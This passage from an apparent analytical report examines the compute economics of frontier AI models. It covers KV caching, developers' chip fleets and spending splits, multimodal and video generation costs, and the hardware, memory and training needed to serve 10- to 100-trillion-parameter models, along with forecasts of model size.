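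If the model reprocessed the entire history at every step, the median step would send about 120,000 tokens through its weights. The KV cache stores the earlier results, so only about 1,100 tokens go through, which cuts this part of the compute by a factor of 110. The cache served 95.7% of all input tokens in the study. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a share of 99.3% for one company's use of Claude and calculates that caching cut the company's bill by 88.6%.

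Agents therefore need far less arithmetic than their token counts suggest, but they still need memory. An agent's history grows as it works. In the sessions behind *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), the average number of cached tokens per turn rose from 70,000 near the start to 372,000 near the end. These caches take up HBM that could otherwise hold more weights, and the chips must read them on every pass. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, cached input accounted for 59.5% of the cost at list prices, and output for 11.2%.

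GPT-4.5 would have been very expensive to run as an agent. OpenAI charged $37.50 per million cached input tokens for it, so the median step would have cost $4.56, and a request with 8.8 such steps would have cost about $40. The same step costs about 6 cents with GPT-4.1.

Long inputs also make users wait longer. Epoch AI measured how long several models took to begin answering prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, with almost no tokens cached. For GPT-5.6 Sol, another 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to the wait at 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at a million, where attention has more comparisons to make. For Claude Opus 5, another 10,000 tokens added about 0.22 seconds at any length, which suggests a design that avoids most of these comparisons.

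At 850,000 tokens, Epoch AI's fitted curves give a delay of about 27 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 15 seconds for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Astra is probably the larger model, but the companies' hardware and queues also affect the delay. An agent that reads most of its history from the cache avoids most of this delay, but it still has to wait for the model at every step, so a slower model's delays add up over a long task.

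### Tools in place of parameters

The research firm Omdia puts annual growth in model size at 5%, though that figure probably starts from an unusually large research model. It thinks agents explain much of the slowdown. In a press release carried by BizTechReports, Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell argues that AI systems increasingly get their performance from tools. For example, a model that needs to add up a million sales records can write a short program and run it on an ordinary processor (CPU), which is much cheaper than doing the work on GPUs. Harrowell expects data centres to move towards one CPU for every GPU. He also sees midsized models being used more to coordinate agents.

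This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Omdia dates the slowdown from 2021 and the leading models shrank in 2023 and 2024, before agents were in wide use. Tools may well have reduced the need for larger models since 2025. But GPUs also have to process agents' long histories, so the saving is smaller than the sales example suggests.

Tools also replace some abilities better than others. Li found that newer models of a given size reason better than older ones but don't recall more facts. Other researchers proposed a "Densing Law", according to which capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this held for facts, scores on Li's factual test would have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month, ten times the rise Li measured.

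A small agent can look facts up, but each search uses compute. A model that stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter needs two to five parameters to hold the year a museum opened. If a search for that year returns 2,000 tokens, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to process them, and does so again in every session that needs the date. The agent also needs enough stored knowledge to search when it should.

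Stored knowledge depends more on total parameters than on active ones, so a sparse model can keep many facts in experts that are idle for most tokens. Reasoning and agents therefore give developers a strong reason to limit active parameters, the ones used to generate each token, but a much weaker reason to limit total parameters.

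## How do developers divide their compute, and what does multimodality take?

Serving users, running reinforcement learning, doing the experiments behind each release, and generating images and video all take chips that a developer could otherwise use to pretrain a larger model. Pretraining one model therefore takes only a small part of a large developer's compute.

### Five fleets

OpenAI's stock of chips grew 17-fold in two years, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This estimate is based on OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. The 90% range for the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from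 OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

Epoch AI also estimates the fleets of four other developers, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1 million | 4.0x |
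| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0x |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain. Their parent companies own far more chips, but use many of them to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google also rents chips to other companies. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind used between a third and two thirds of Google's running chips in 2025, but says the estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

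### Fleets have outgrown the largest run

The five fleets together grew about fourfold in 2025, but the largest known training run less than doubled in the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own runs show a similar gap. By Epoch AI's estimates, Astra took between 1.6 and 8 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained about two years earlier.

This gap may be recent. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that OpenAI's fleet had been growing about as fast as the training compute of frontier models, roughly four- to fivefold a year. Epoch has little data on closed models released after early 2025, so the apparent slowdown depends on a handful of estimates.

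By a rough estimate, training Astra, including the stages after pretraining, took about 4% of the compute that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in a year. Running at 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak speed, that fleet could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Astra's actual share was probably lower because the fleet kept growing in 2026, when OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute, about three times as much as in 2025.

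xAI concentrated its chips far more. By the same calculation, Grok 4 took about 20% of what xAI's fleet at the end of 2024 could do in a year. The developer with the smallest of the five fleets therefore trained the model with the most compute on record in 2025. If OpenAI had put 20% of a year's capacity into Astra instead of 4%, the square-root rule suggests a model just over twice as large.

### Experiments, final runs and inference

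OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI attributes $5 billion of it to research and training and $1.8 billion to inference, based on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost only about $500 million, and GPT-4.5, its largest model of the period, probably accounted for most of that. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 is about 63,000 H100s running for 122 days at $2.12 per GPU-hour, which comes to roughly $390 million, or about 6% of the year's compute spending.

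The rest of the research budget paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that were never released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock market listings in January 2026 required them to publish their accounts.

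The next table combines these figures with Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic and the two Chinese companies. The figures in the last column cover slightly different periods from those in the first column.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Inference | Research share | Final runs as a share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 10% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | 50% | Unknown |
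| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 23% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12% |

These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

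Denain and Wu expected companies that trail the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

OpenAI's even split between research and serving users in 2025 is also uncertain. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* cites leaked audited accounts showing that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives a further $6.1 billion for cost of revenue, which includes serving users. Research would make up 64% of those payments combined, but they may cover more than compute, and OpenAI also rented chips from other companies. A research share between half and two thirds seems reasonable.

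More recent figures for Anthropic don't separate spending on research from spending on serving customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total compute bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and the research firm Sacra gives $9.9 billion for the third.

The growth of inference doesn't mean that OpenAI had less compute for research. Half of its fleet at the end of 2025 was about 900,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as 74% of its fleet a year earlier. Researchers also use more inference themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

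This division of compute helps explain why models are small compared with developers' chip fleets, but not why parameter counts have grown more slowly than the compute used to train each model.

### How images, sound and video become tokens

Multimodal models process images, sound or video as well as text. Inside a transformer, a token is a list of numbers that can represent part of a picture as easily as part of a word.

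Developers commonly cut an image into small squares and have a network called an encoder turn each square into one token. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into squares of 32 by 32, becomes 1,024 tokens, about as many as 730 English words would take. Sound can be cut into short slices in the same way. At 25 slices a second, a minute of speech becomes 1,500 tokens, whereas a transcript of the same minute might need about 200.

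If a model processes video at one frame per second and uses 256 tokens per frame, a minute of video takes about 15,000 tokens and an hour takes more than 900,000. Each token takes the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter, so video input can greatly increase the compute a request needs without making the model any larger.

The encoder typically adds between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, which is negligible in a model with trillions. Some designs add more, such as Meta's largest Llama 3.2 vision model from 2024, which added about 20 billion parameters for images to a text model with 70 billion.

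### Does multimodal training change the best size?

Images and video add to the supply of training data, and by the 6-FLOP rule every extra token uses compute without adding parameters. Suppose half of a model's pretraining compute goes to images and video, and the model learns nothing from them that helps with text. Under the square-root rule, the best model size for text is then 29% smaller than if all the compute had gone to text.

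Other effects work in the opposite direction. A model that has to recognise objects, places and voices must store more, which in a sparse model favours more total parameters rather than more active ones. Extra data also matters most to a developer that is running out of text, though Nesov's estimate of the supply already includes that data.

Developers have a separate reason to keep active parameters low in models used for live conversation, because a spoken reply has to begin within a fraction of a second. This limit on response time doesn't restrict the size of models that work on a problem for an hour.

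The leading developers don't publish how much of their training data or compute goes to each type of material, so outsiders can't tell which of these effects is largest.

### What it costs to generate a video

Generating video takes far more compute than reading it. Most video generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines the whole clip over many steps. At each step, the model processes every token of the clip.

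Take a ten-second clip with 24 frames a second and 1,280 by 720 pixels per frame. If each token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels across four frames, the clip has 216,000 tokens. With 40 refinement steps, a model with 20 billion parameters needs

2 × 20 billion × 216,000 × 40 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

A 500-token answer from a language model with 100 billion active parameters takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, about 3,500 times less than the video. The video figure excludes attention, which compares all 216,000 tokens with one another and could add several times that figure. The difference in chip time is smaller than the difference in FLOP, because text generation leaves the arithmetic circuits idle much of the time.

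Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates that a ten-second clip from OpenAI's video generator, Sora, took about 40 minutes of GPU time and cost $1.30. This is about $2 per GPU-hour, a typical rental price for an H100. Sacra puts the compute for video at roughly 100 times that for text. Prices suggest a larger gap for short answers, since $1.30 would buy 130,000 output tokens from GPT-4o, enough for 260 answers of 500 tokens. They suggest a smaller gap for agents, since $1.30 would pay for only about 20 typical coding-agent steps with GPT-4.1.

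### OpenAI drops Sora

OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025 and announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app, the website and the API for developers. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora had been "consuming significant compute" while all the leading developers were short of chips. OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. OpenAI also decided against offering video generation in ChatGPT, and moved the Sora team to simulating the physical world for robotics.

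Compute was one of several problems with Sora. Copyright holders had objected to the app, and its monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February, according to Sacra. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described the closure as part of a move towards business customers ahead of a possible stock market listing. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI considered Sora's compute more valuable elsewhere, but these reports don't include a figure for how much Sora used.

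Sacra gives a figure of $15 million a day for video generation. At $1.30 per clip, that would mean 11.5 million clips a day and about 320,000 GPUs running around the clock. If those were H100s, they would be 18% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The $15 million figure looks too high for an app with about 5 million monthly users, because each user would have had to make more than two clips every day. At ten clips per user per month, the app would have needed about 46,000 GPUs, or less than 3% of the fleet.

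Estimates of training compute are no better. Epoch AI estimates that Sora Turbo, the version OpenAI released in December 2024, took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That range extends from a tenth of the lowest estimate for GPT-4o to twice the highest. Denain and Wu attribute about 40% of MiniMax's compute for final training runs to a video model, Hailuo 02, but their 90% range for its cost is $5 million to $51 million. MiniMax also depends on video far more than OpenAI does, and got about a third of its 2025 revenue from Hailuo.

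No reliable figure exists for the share of compute that any leading developer devotes to images, sound and video. Epoch AI's fleet estimates don't separate these uses from language models. Multimodality may have slowed the growth of model size, but nobody has shown that it did.

Video generation is unlikely to have had a large effect on the size of OpenAI's language models. Even if Sora had used 18% of OpenAI's chips, moving those chips to language models would have given them only 22% more compute. By the square-root rule, that is enough for a model about 10% larger.

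## What would it take to serve models of 10 to 100 trillion parameters?

One of Nvidia's current 72-chip racks can serve a model with 10 trillion parameters for much less than customers already pay. A model with 100 trillion would need about five racks of Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, or one of its larger planned Kyber racks. On the Rubin racks, it would probably cost about three times as much per token. Training such a model and finding enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) look like bigger obstacles.

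### Ten trillion parameters on one rack

Nesov calculated the cost of serving a model with 10 trillion total parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, on a GB300 rack. The rack's 72 chips have 21 terabytes of HBM in total. At 8 bits each, the weights take up about half of that, and the KV caches of the requests in progress fill the rest.

Under Nesov's rule that cache size grows with the square root of active parameters, the cache needs about 230 kilobytes per token. Nesov assumes that requests average 500,000 tokens. A request of that length takes 115 gigabytes, so about 87 requests fit in the rack.

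The chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast they process input. A million input tokens take 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One chip running at 60% of its 8-bit peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second processes them in 0.24 hours. Nesov uses $3.30 per chip-hour, the price of multi-year rentals in late 2025, which gives $0.79 per million input tokens.

Reading memory limits the speed of output. On each pass, the chips read a request's 115-gigabyte cache and its share of the weights, which is also about 115 gigabytes. If each pass yields three tokens, a million tokens take 333,000 passes:

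333,000 passes × 230 gigabytes ≈ 77 million gigabytes

One chip reads 8 terabytes per second at best. At 70% of that speed, it needs 3.8 hours, which costs about $12.50.

With these figures, a pass takes about 50 milliseconds and each user gets about 60 tokens per second, not counting network delays. The whole rack generates about 5,300 tokens per second and draws about 160 kilowatts, including its share of the network equipment's power.

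The output cost depends heavily on request length. If requests averaged 50,000 tokens, ten times as many would fit and output would cost about a tenth as much, though arithmetic would begin to limit the speed. Output would cost more with fewer requests in progress, reaching about $60 per million tokens with only ten of the long ones. The price of chips matters less. The more recent three-year rental price of $3.96 per chip-hour would raise the original output cost from $12.50 to $15 per million tokens.

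### What customers pay

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. If Mythos 5 is the size Nesov assumes, Anthropic's launch prices were about 13 times the serving cost for input and four times for output.

Most of what an agent reads comes from the cache, at a much lower price. The next table breaks down a million tokens of agent traffic, assuming that 2% is output, 90% of the input comes from the cache, and cached input costs a tenth of the normal price.

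| Type of token | Number | Revenue | Serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 98,000 | $0.98 | $0.08 |
| Cached input | 882,000 | $0.88 | Counted as zero |
| Output | 20,000 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Total | 1 million | $2.86 | $0.33 |

The gross margin is about 88%, before research and training costs. The true margin for this hypothetical model would be somewhat lower, because storing caches between an agent's steps also costs money. Nesov notes that the analyst firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's margin on API sales above 85% in July 2026.

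Anthropic has since cut its prices. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input, so the same million tokens would bring in $1.76. If Fable 5.2 costs as much to run as Nesov's model, the margin would still be 81%.

At these prices, a developer could sell a 10-trillion-parameter model profitably, but this doesn't confirm that Mythos 5 or Astra is that large. A much smaller model would earn a higher margin at the same price, and a model that cost twice as much to serve as the 10-trillion-parameter one would still be profitable.

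Customers can also pay for speed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a fast mode costs twice the standard price. An operator can speed up output by processing fewer requests at once. If the GB300 rack handled 43 long requests instead of 87, each user would get about 80 tokens per second instead of 60, and output would cost about $19 per million tokens. Anthropic hasn't explained the workings of its fast mode, which may use other methods.

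### A hundred trillion parameters

At 4 bits each, 100 trillion weights take up 50 terabytes. Reserving another 50 terabytes for caches brings the total to 100 terabytes. A Rubin rack has about 20 terabytes of memory, the same as a GB300 rack, but reads it almost three times as fast. NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that Rubin racks had begun shipping.

Five of these racks could run the model as a pipeline, each holding a fifth of the layers. If the model has 30 times as many total parameters as active ones, 3.3 trillion are active. By Nesov's rule, a request of 500,000 tokens then needs a cache of about 183 gigabytes. The five racks can hold 274 such requests, in five batches of about 55.

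With the same efficiency and three tokens per pass as before, each user would get about 55 tokens per second. A few milliseconds of delay at each crossing between racks would lower that to perhaps 45.

The five racks would draw about a megawatt and would generate 15,000 tokens per second without those delays. Nesov puts the rent for a gigawatt of AI chips at $15.6 billion a year. At that rate, the five racks would cost about $1,860 an hour, or $0.90 per million input tokens and $34 per million output tokens.

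The model is ten times the size of the one on the GB300 rack, but its output costs only 2.7 times as much because it has 2.6 times as many active parameters and its cache is 1.6 times as large. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 also halves the memory they need. If the model lost too much quality at 4 bits, the operator would need about ten racks instead of five.

A single Kyber rack with the planned 110 terabytes of HBM would be much better, because all 274 requests could share each reading of the weights, instead of the 55 in one batch. Each user would get up to about 170 tokens per second, and output would cost about $10 per million tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* reported that the 2025 design would draw up to 600 kilowatts, compared with about 120 kilowatts for a Blackwell rack. Nesov's cost assumptions imply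 about 960 kilowatts for a Kyber rack and its share of the network.

A large developer could easily keep such hardware busy. If output is 2% of traffic, five Rubin racks would handle about 46 million tokens a minute, or 0.3% of the traffic through OpenAI's API. Serving all of that traffic with the 100-trillion-parameter model would take about 1,650 racks for output and 220 for new input. Together they would draw about 390 megawatts, a fifth of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Serving the same traffic with the 10-trillion-parameter model on GB300 racks would take about 200 megawatts.

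A model with few users would cost far more per token to run. With 27 long requests in progress instead of 274, output from the five Rubin racks would cost about $290 per million tokens.

### Why an earlier estimate was $3,000

In December 2024, Erdil estimated that existing hardware could serve a 100-trillion-parameter version of GPT-4 at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. Nesov estimates that serving a 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028, on four Kyber racks with 8-bit weights, would cost $46 per million output tokens. With a 70% gross margin and typical agent traffic, it could sell for $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens.

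Erdil did not break down the $3,000, but a rough calculation shows where the difference could come from. At 16 bits each, 100 trillion weights take up 200 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 1,400 H200 chips. At Erdil's price of $3 per chip-hour, those chips cost $4,250 an hour. Their output would cost $3,000 per million tokens if they generated about 390 tokens per second, enough for 26 users at 15 tokens per second each.

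Compared with that system, the five Rubin racks are about 88 times cheaper per token:

- The hardware costs 2.3 times less per hour, mainly because 4-bit weights need a quarter of the memory.
- Each user gets tokens 3.7 times as fast, thanks to faster memory and three tokens per pass.
- About ten times as many requests share the weights.

Batching therefore accounts for the largest part of the difference. Erdil's system would have spread the model over about 180 eight-chip servers, and the slow links between them would have made it hard to process large batches quickly. By Erdil's later rule that the time per token grows with the square root of a model's size, a model 50 times as large as GPT-4 would take about seven times as long per token. It would generate about 9 tokens per second, close to the bottom of Erdil's range, compared with an estimated 61 for GPT-4.

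Sparsity probably matters less in this comparison. GPT-4's leaked design, scaled up 50-fold, would have 14 trillion active parameters, four times as many as the Rubin example. But at 390 tokens per second, the H200s would be using less than 1% of their peak arithmetic speed, so reducing the arithmetic would hardly have helped. Reducing it would have helped with much larger batches and when processing input.

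The lower cost weakens Erdil's main argument against such large models. Erdil expected most customers to prefer models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reason for longer, partly because using a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost almost as much as hiring a person. At $3,000 per million tokens and 15 tokens per second, an hour of continuous output costs $162. On the five Rubin racks, an hour would cost less than $7 and produce almost four times as much output. But smaller models have also become cheaper, so a 100-trillion-parameter model would still have to be worth the extra cost.

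### Kyber's reported delay

Nvidia designed its Kyber rack to connect 144 Rubin Ultra chips, twice as many as its current Oberon racks. At its conference in March 2026, the company also presented systems that link several racks optically, as Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) of SemiAnalysis describe in *Nvidia*.

In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the delay to the circuit board that connects the chips to the network switches. The board, which would replace more than 20,000 cables, has 78 layers and covers almost a square metre. SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled a stopgap that joined two Oberon racks, because its largest customers didn't want to run two racks as one machine. SemiAnalysis expected the eight-rack optical system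 to arrive late or in small numbers.

Nvidia also reduced the Rubin Ultra chip from four compute dies (separate pieces of silicon) to two, according to Tom's Hardware. If each die keeps the same number of memory stacks, a Kyber rack would have 55 terabytes of HBM instead of 110.

Nvidia responded that its roadmap was "intact". In November, its management said Rubin Ultra would arrive in 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, in 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). These dates are compatible with the reported delay, because Nvidia could ship Rubin Ultra on time in Oberon racks.

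Nvidia may also give each chip less memory than planned. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies, and Nvidia had planned stacks of 12 for Rubin Ultra, using a new type of HBM called HBM4E. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* reported that Nvidia was testing designs with as little as 192 gigabytes per chip and the older HBM4. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move towards stacks of eight.

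The next table shows how many racks the 100-trillion-parameter model would need with each design, if its weights and caches take up 100 terabytes. The capacities assume four memory stacks per compute die, and the speeds leave out network delays.

| Chip and memory | HBM per chip | Chips per rack | HBM per rack | Racks needed | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 12-high HBM4 | 288 GB | 72 | 21 TB | 5 | 55 |
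| Rubin Ultra with four dies, 12-high HBM4E | 768 GB | 144 (Kyber) | 110 TB | 1 | 170 |
| Rubin Ultra with two dies, 12-high HBM4E | 384 GB | 144 (Kyber) | 55 TB | 2 | 110 |
| Rubin Ultra with two dies, 12-high HBM4E | 384 GB | 72 | 28 TB | 4 | 70 |
| Rubin Ultra with two dies, 8-high HBM4E | 256 GB | 72 | 18 TB | 6 | 75 |
| Rubin Ultra with two dies, 8-high HBM4 | 192 GB | 72 | 14 TB | 8 | 60 |

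With 8-high HBM4E stacks instead of 12-high, the operator needs 50% more chips, but users would get tokens slightly faster because each stack holds less data and takes less time to read. A delay to Kyber has a greater effect on speed and cost, because the operator has to split the model across more racks. Neither change makes a 100-trillion-parameter model impossible to serve.

### The supply and price of memory

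Nvidia is considering less memory per chip because HBM is scarce. The research firm TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50 to 60% in 2027 but still fall short of demand, and expects prices to rise sharply, according to Wallstreetcn's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*. In August, TrendForce reported that Nvidia was evaluating three lower-memory designs alongside the original and had not decided. It thought Nvidia cared most about memory speed, followed by the number of chips it could ship. Shorter stacks would let Nvidia build more chips from the same supply of memory.

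Reading the weights would also take about a quarter longer if suppliers can't make HBM4E reliably in time. In that case, TrendForce expects each data pin in Rubin Ultra's memory to run at 11 to 12 gigabits per second instead of 14 to 16.

DIGITIMES's *HBM4價格翻3倍 NVIDIA Vera Rubin機櫃成本上看910萬美元* (2026) reported in June that HBM4 prices had tripled. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that a Rubin rack would cost up to $9.1 million in 2027 and expected Nvidia to pass the increase on to customers. At that price, five racks would cost about $45 million. The rent used for the $34 estimate comes to about $16 million a year, so paying for the racks would take almost three years, not counting the building or the electricity. The cost of output may therefore be higher than $34.

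By August, Nvidia had committed to buy $160 billion of memory to secure its future supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

In *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, Levi Li (2026) points out that the memory shortage could force AI developers to reconsider how many chips they need for large models. When memory is scarce, extra total parameters cost more than Nesov assumes, because the 100 terabytes needed for one copy of a 100-trillion-parameter model could instead hold ten copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at the same precision, including their caches.

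### Other chips

Google's TPU 8i system is an alternative to Nvidia's racks. By Nesov's figures, one pod has 295 terabytes of HBM, so the 100-trillion-parameter model and its caches would fill only a third of it. Earlier TPU systems connect each chip to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so a message to a distant chip passes through several others. The new design shortens these routes, which helps when tokens have to reach experts all over the pod. Nesov expects Google to finish installing these pods in 2027, but thinks that at first only Google DeepMind may be able to afford to build its leading model around them.

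Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra is better suited to smaller models. It links 64 chips with a combined 6 terabytes of HBM. Two of these systems could serve the 10-trillion-parameter model with 4-bit weights at about 50 tokens per second. The 100-trillion-parameter model would need 17 of them in a pipeline and would generate only about 7 tokens per second.

Nesov guesses that Anthropic serves Claude Opus 4.8 on this hardware. If the model has 3 trillion total parameters and 650 billion active ones, it costs about $0.57 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens to run, compared with prices of $5 and $25. Running it is only about 30% cheaper than running the 10-trillion-parameter model on a GB300 rack, because the older chips do less work per dollar of rent.

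AMD could be another supplier. Nesov estimates that two of its Helios racks, linked together and upgraded to 12-high HBM4E, would come close to what a 240-trillion-parameter model needs. AMD has not announced such a system.

Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer and keeps the weights in memory on the wafer, which is far faster than HBM but much smaller. Its WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 32 wafers. A 10-trillion-parameter model would fill 114, and a 100-trillion-parameter model more than 1,100, with no space left for caches. This design can run a model of Kimi K3's size very fast but is poorly suited to one with 100 trillion parameters.

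### Training a 100-trillion-parameter model

Training is a much larger undertaking than serving. With a total-to-active ratio of 30, the model has 3.3 trillion active parameters. At 240 training tokens for each of them, the ratio Nesov derives for a model this sparse, it would train on 800 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.3 trillion parameters × 800 trillion tokens ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is 17 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and would take the 100,000 GPUs OpenAI used for Astra about five years.

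A developer would need about 4,100 Rubin racks, drawing roughly 850 megawatts, to finish the training run in 90 days at 40% of peak 8-bit speed. Renting them would cost about $3.3 billion at Nesov's prices, and buying them $37 billion at Bernstein's estimate. With the older Blackwell chips, the same run would need about 2.3 gigawatts, more than all the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. By comparison, five Rubin racks are enough to start serving the model.

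A less sparse model would need even more compute. If one in eight parameters were active, a 100-trillion-parameter model would have 12.5 trillion active parameters, and training it on 120 tokens per active parameter would take 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For the next few years, a model of this size is therefore practical only if it is very sparse.

The other difficulty is finding 800 trillion tokens. A developer with 200 trillion unique tokens, Nesov's generous estimate, would have to train on them four times. Jha and colleagues found that the performance of their small sparse models began to decline at that level of repetition.

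A developer could instead train a model that is larger than ideal for its compute. Nesov suggests dividing the data shortage equally between repeating data and enlarging the model. A 100-trillion-parameter model would then need only 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about seven times Astra's compute, and 320 trillion tokens, or 1.6 passes over the data. However, an equal split probably makes the model too large when the shortage is this moderate.

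RL training would add to these requirements. Generating the 2,000 rounds of 100,000-token attempts from the earlier example would take at least 42 days at the 55 tokens per second of the five Rubin racks. A Kyber rack with 110 terabytes would cut that to 14 days, so a delay to Kyber could slow the training of very large models as well as their use.

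## How large will frontier models be by 2031?

Nesov projects that the largest models will grow from 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. Two plausible changes to the assumptions behind the 2028 figure cut it to 33 trillion. Erdil's forecasts from December 2024 were much more cautious, and they can now be compared with what has happened since.

### Erdil's two forecasts

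Erdil gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, those corresponding to GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil expected that generation to arrive probably in the first half of 2025. The table compares six leading models from 2025 with GPT-4, which had 1.8 trillion parameters according to a leak.

| Model | Total parameters | Larger than GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|
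| GPT-4.5 | 5 to 7 trillion (Interconnects' guess) | Very likely |
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion (Musk) | Yes, if Musk is right |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 trillion (Li) | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 trillion (Nesov) | Probably |
| GPT-5 | 2 trillion (Li) | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | At least 405 billion (Nikolić) | Unclear |

Nesov estimates the size of Opus 4 from the hardware that Anthropic probably uses to serve it. Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra system has about 6 terabytes of HBM, and if 8-bit weights fill half of that, the model has 3 trillion parameters. Musk has said that "Opus" has 5 trillion.

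The forecast probably came true, since four of the six models are likely to be larger than GPT-4. If either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4 is actually smaller than GPT-4, the result would depend on GPT-5, for which estimates conflict. The corrected scoring in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* gives GPT-5 only 1.3 trillion parameters, and Nesov suspects that even GPT-5.1 used the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, which would make GPT-5.1 much smaller than GPT-4.

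Erdil also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the new generation came out. Tenfold growth would mean reaching 30 trillion parameters by February 2028 if the period starts with Grok 3, or 20 trillion by August 2028 if it starts with GPT-5 at 2 trillion.

If GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos have 10 trillion parameters, which is unconfirmed, the largest models grew 3.3-fold in the 22 months after Grok 3. They would have to triple again in the next 14 months to exceed the forecast. Grok 5 would be only twice the size of Grok 3, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*.

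Erdil's forecast looks more likely than not to hold, although one set of estimates would already contradict it. The first version of Li's factual-recall method put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 6 to 41 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule. But Li had used that same model to sort the hardest questions into tiers, so its score is a poor guide to its size. Knowing the sizes of Astra and Mythos would help most in testing the forecast.

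### Nesov's projection

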